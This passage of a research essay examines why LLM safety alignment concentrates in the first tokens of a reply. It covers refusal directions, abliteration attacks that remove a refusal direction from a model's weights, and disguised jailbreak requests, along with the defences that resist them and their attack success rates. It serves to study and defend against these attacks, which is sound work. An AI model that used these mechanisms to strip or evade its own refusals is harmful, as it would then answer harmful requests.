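Labunets considers only the first token of each refusal, although real training uses every token. This simplification is reasonable if safety training mostly changes how replies begin, as Qi and colleagues (2024) found. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the chat and pretrained versions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' token probabilities are identical. On harmful prompts, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later.

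The gradient formula helps explain the decline. When a model already assigns the next token a probability near 1, the weighted average nearly equals that token's output vector, so the two terms almost cancel. If the three-token model gave "I" a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, training it to output "I" would push the activation by only (0.05, −0.01), compared with (2.6, 0.6) before.

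*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem about supervised training and DPO. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even a pretrained model can predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The theorem assumes that these predictions become almost certain. In pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. Later tokens should therefore still influence training somewhat, which fits the smaller but non-zero divergence that Bach and colleagues measured.

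Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a different argument, because it scores whole replies that the model has written. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that lowers a reply's expected harm and penalizes departures from the original model. The harm-related part of the gradient at each token position is the covariance between the gradient of the chosen token's log probability and the expected harm of the finished reply once the model has chosen that token.

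Suppose that starting with "I" leads to an expected harm of 0.02 and starting with "Sure" leads to 0.9. This large difference gives training a strong signal at the first token. If the reply has reached "I cannot" and every possible next token leads to an expected harm of 0.01, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing about harm at that position. The signal disappears completely only if the opening determines whether the reply is harmful, which isn't always the case, since a model can start to comply and then stop. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings during training, as Qi and colleagues pointed out, so it gets little practice at recovering from them.

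These arguments concern positions in the reply, and Labunets connects them to directions. If most of the training signal comes from the first few tokens, and those tokens are nearly always the same, most of the signal pushes activations in the same direction.

### Refusals that begin with something else

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues also argued, before Labunets did, that short, formulaic refusals concentrate refusal in one direction (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, 2025). They fine-tuned three chat models on longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic before declining and explaining why. The training data contained 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after the researchers removed a single refusal direction from its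 weights.

| Model | Original: before → after | Longer refusals: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The effect is large, and it appears in models up to seven times the size of OLMo-2 1B. But the new refusals differed in length and content as well as in their openings, and the original models used for comparison had no extra training. The refusal may also have been triggered after the overview, where a direction computed before the reply would miss it.

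In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training pretrained versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B on closely matched data. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction's strength relative to the average activation peaked around layers 22 to 30 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

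Nguyen and colleagues conclude that both the training method and the data shape refusal. Their reasoning condition doesn't separate these effects very well, because it also changes how replies begin. If the model reasons about harmful and harmless requests alike, the first token no longer has to distinguish refusal from compliance. Strength spread over many layers also doesn't imply a large number of directions. Pan and colleagues examined the directions themselves and found that one dominated at the last layer after training on two fixed labels, but not after training on whole replies.

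### Whether more directions would stop jailbreaks

Labunets tested the fine-tuned models by removing a direction, which requires access to the model's activations, but did not test whether they resist jailbreak prompts. A model that resists the removal can still be vulnerable to jailbreak prompts, because varied openings affect how it produces a refusal but not necessarily which requests it recognizes as harmful.

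Suppose a model represents the harmfulness of a request as a single number, its harm signal. The model doubles this number and sends the result to one output for requests about fraud and to another for requests about weapons, because the two kinds of refusal begin differently. It refuses if either output exceeds 0.5. As in the earlier example, the harm signal is 0.8 for a plain harmful request and 0.2 for a disguised one.

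| Request | Outputs | Outputs without the average refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request about fraud | (1.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.8) |
| Plain request about weapons | (0, 1.6) | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| Disguised request about fraud | (0.4, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) |

Both plain requests still have an output above 0.5 after the removal, so the model keeps refusing them. If all refusals used one shared output, removing it would leave zero and the model would answer. Even the intact model answers the disguised request, because both outputs depend on the same weak harm signal.

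Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that spreading refusal out doesn't by itself stop jailbreaks. On 2,000 jailbreak prompts, attacks against Llama succeeded 45.3% of the time after training with reasoning, only slightly less than the 47.8% after ordinary supervised training. ORPO lowered the rate to 21.8%, even though its refusal signal was concentrated in fewer layers. In Qwen, the rates were 36.6% with reasoning, 35.3% with ordinary supervised training and 18.8% with ORPO.

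*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) provides better evidence that additional directions can help. Its method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from the model's activations on harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats this, each time removing all the directions found so far. Across six jailbreak methods and five models, this lowered the average attack success rate to 1.6%, a reduction of at least 90% for each model. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average.

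Coalson and Hong trained the models on refusals the models had written themselves, so the openings were probably no more varied than usual. Training can therefore create several refusal directions without varied openings if it keeps the model from relying on the first direction. The 5,000 harmful prompts used in this training may also have taught the models to recognize more kinds of harm. Coalson and Hong found that jailbreaks couldn't fully suppress all of the new directions at once. In the example, this would mean that the models may have gained both a second way to refuse and a second harm signal that the disguise leaves intact.
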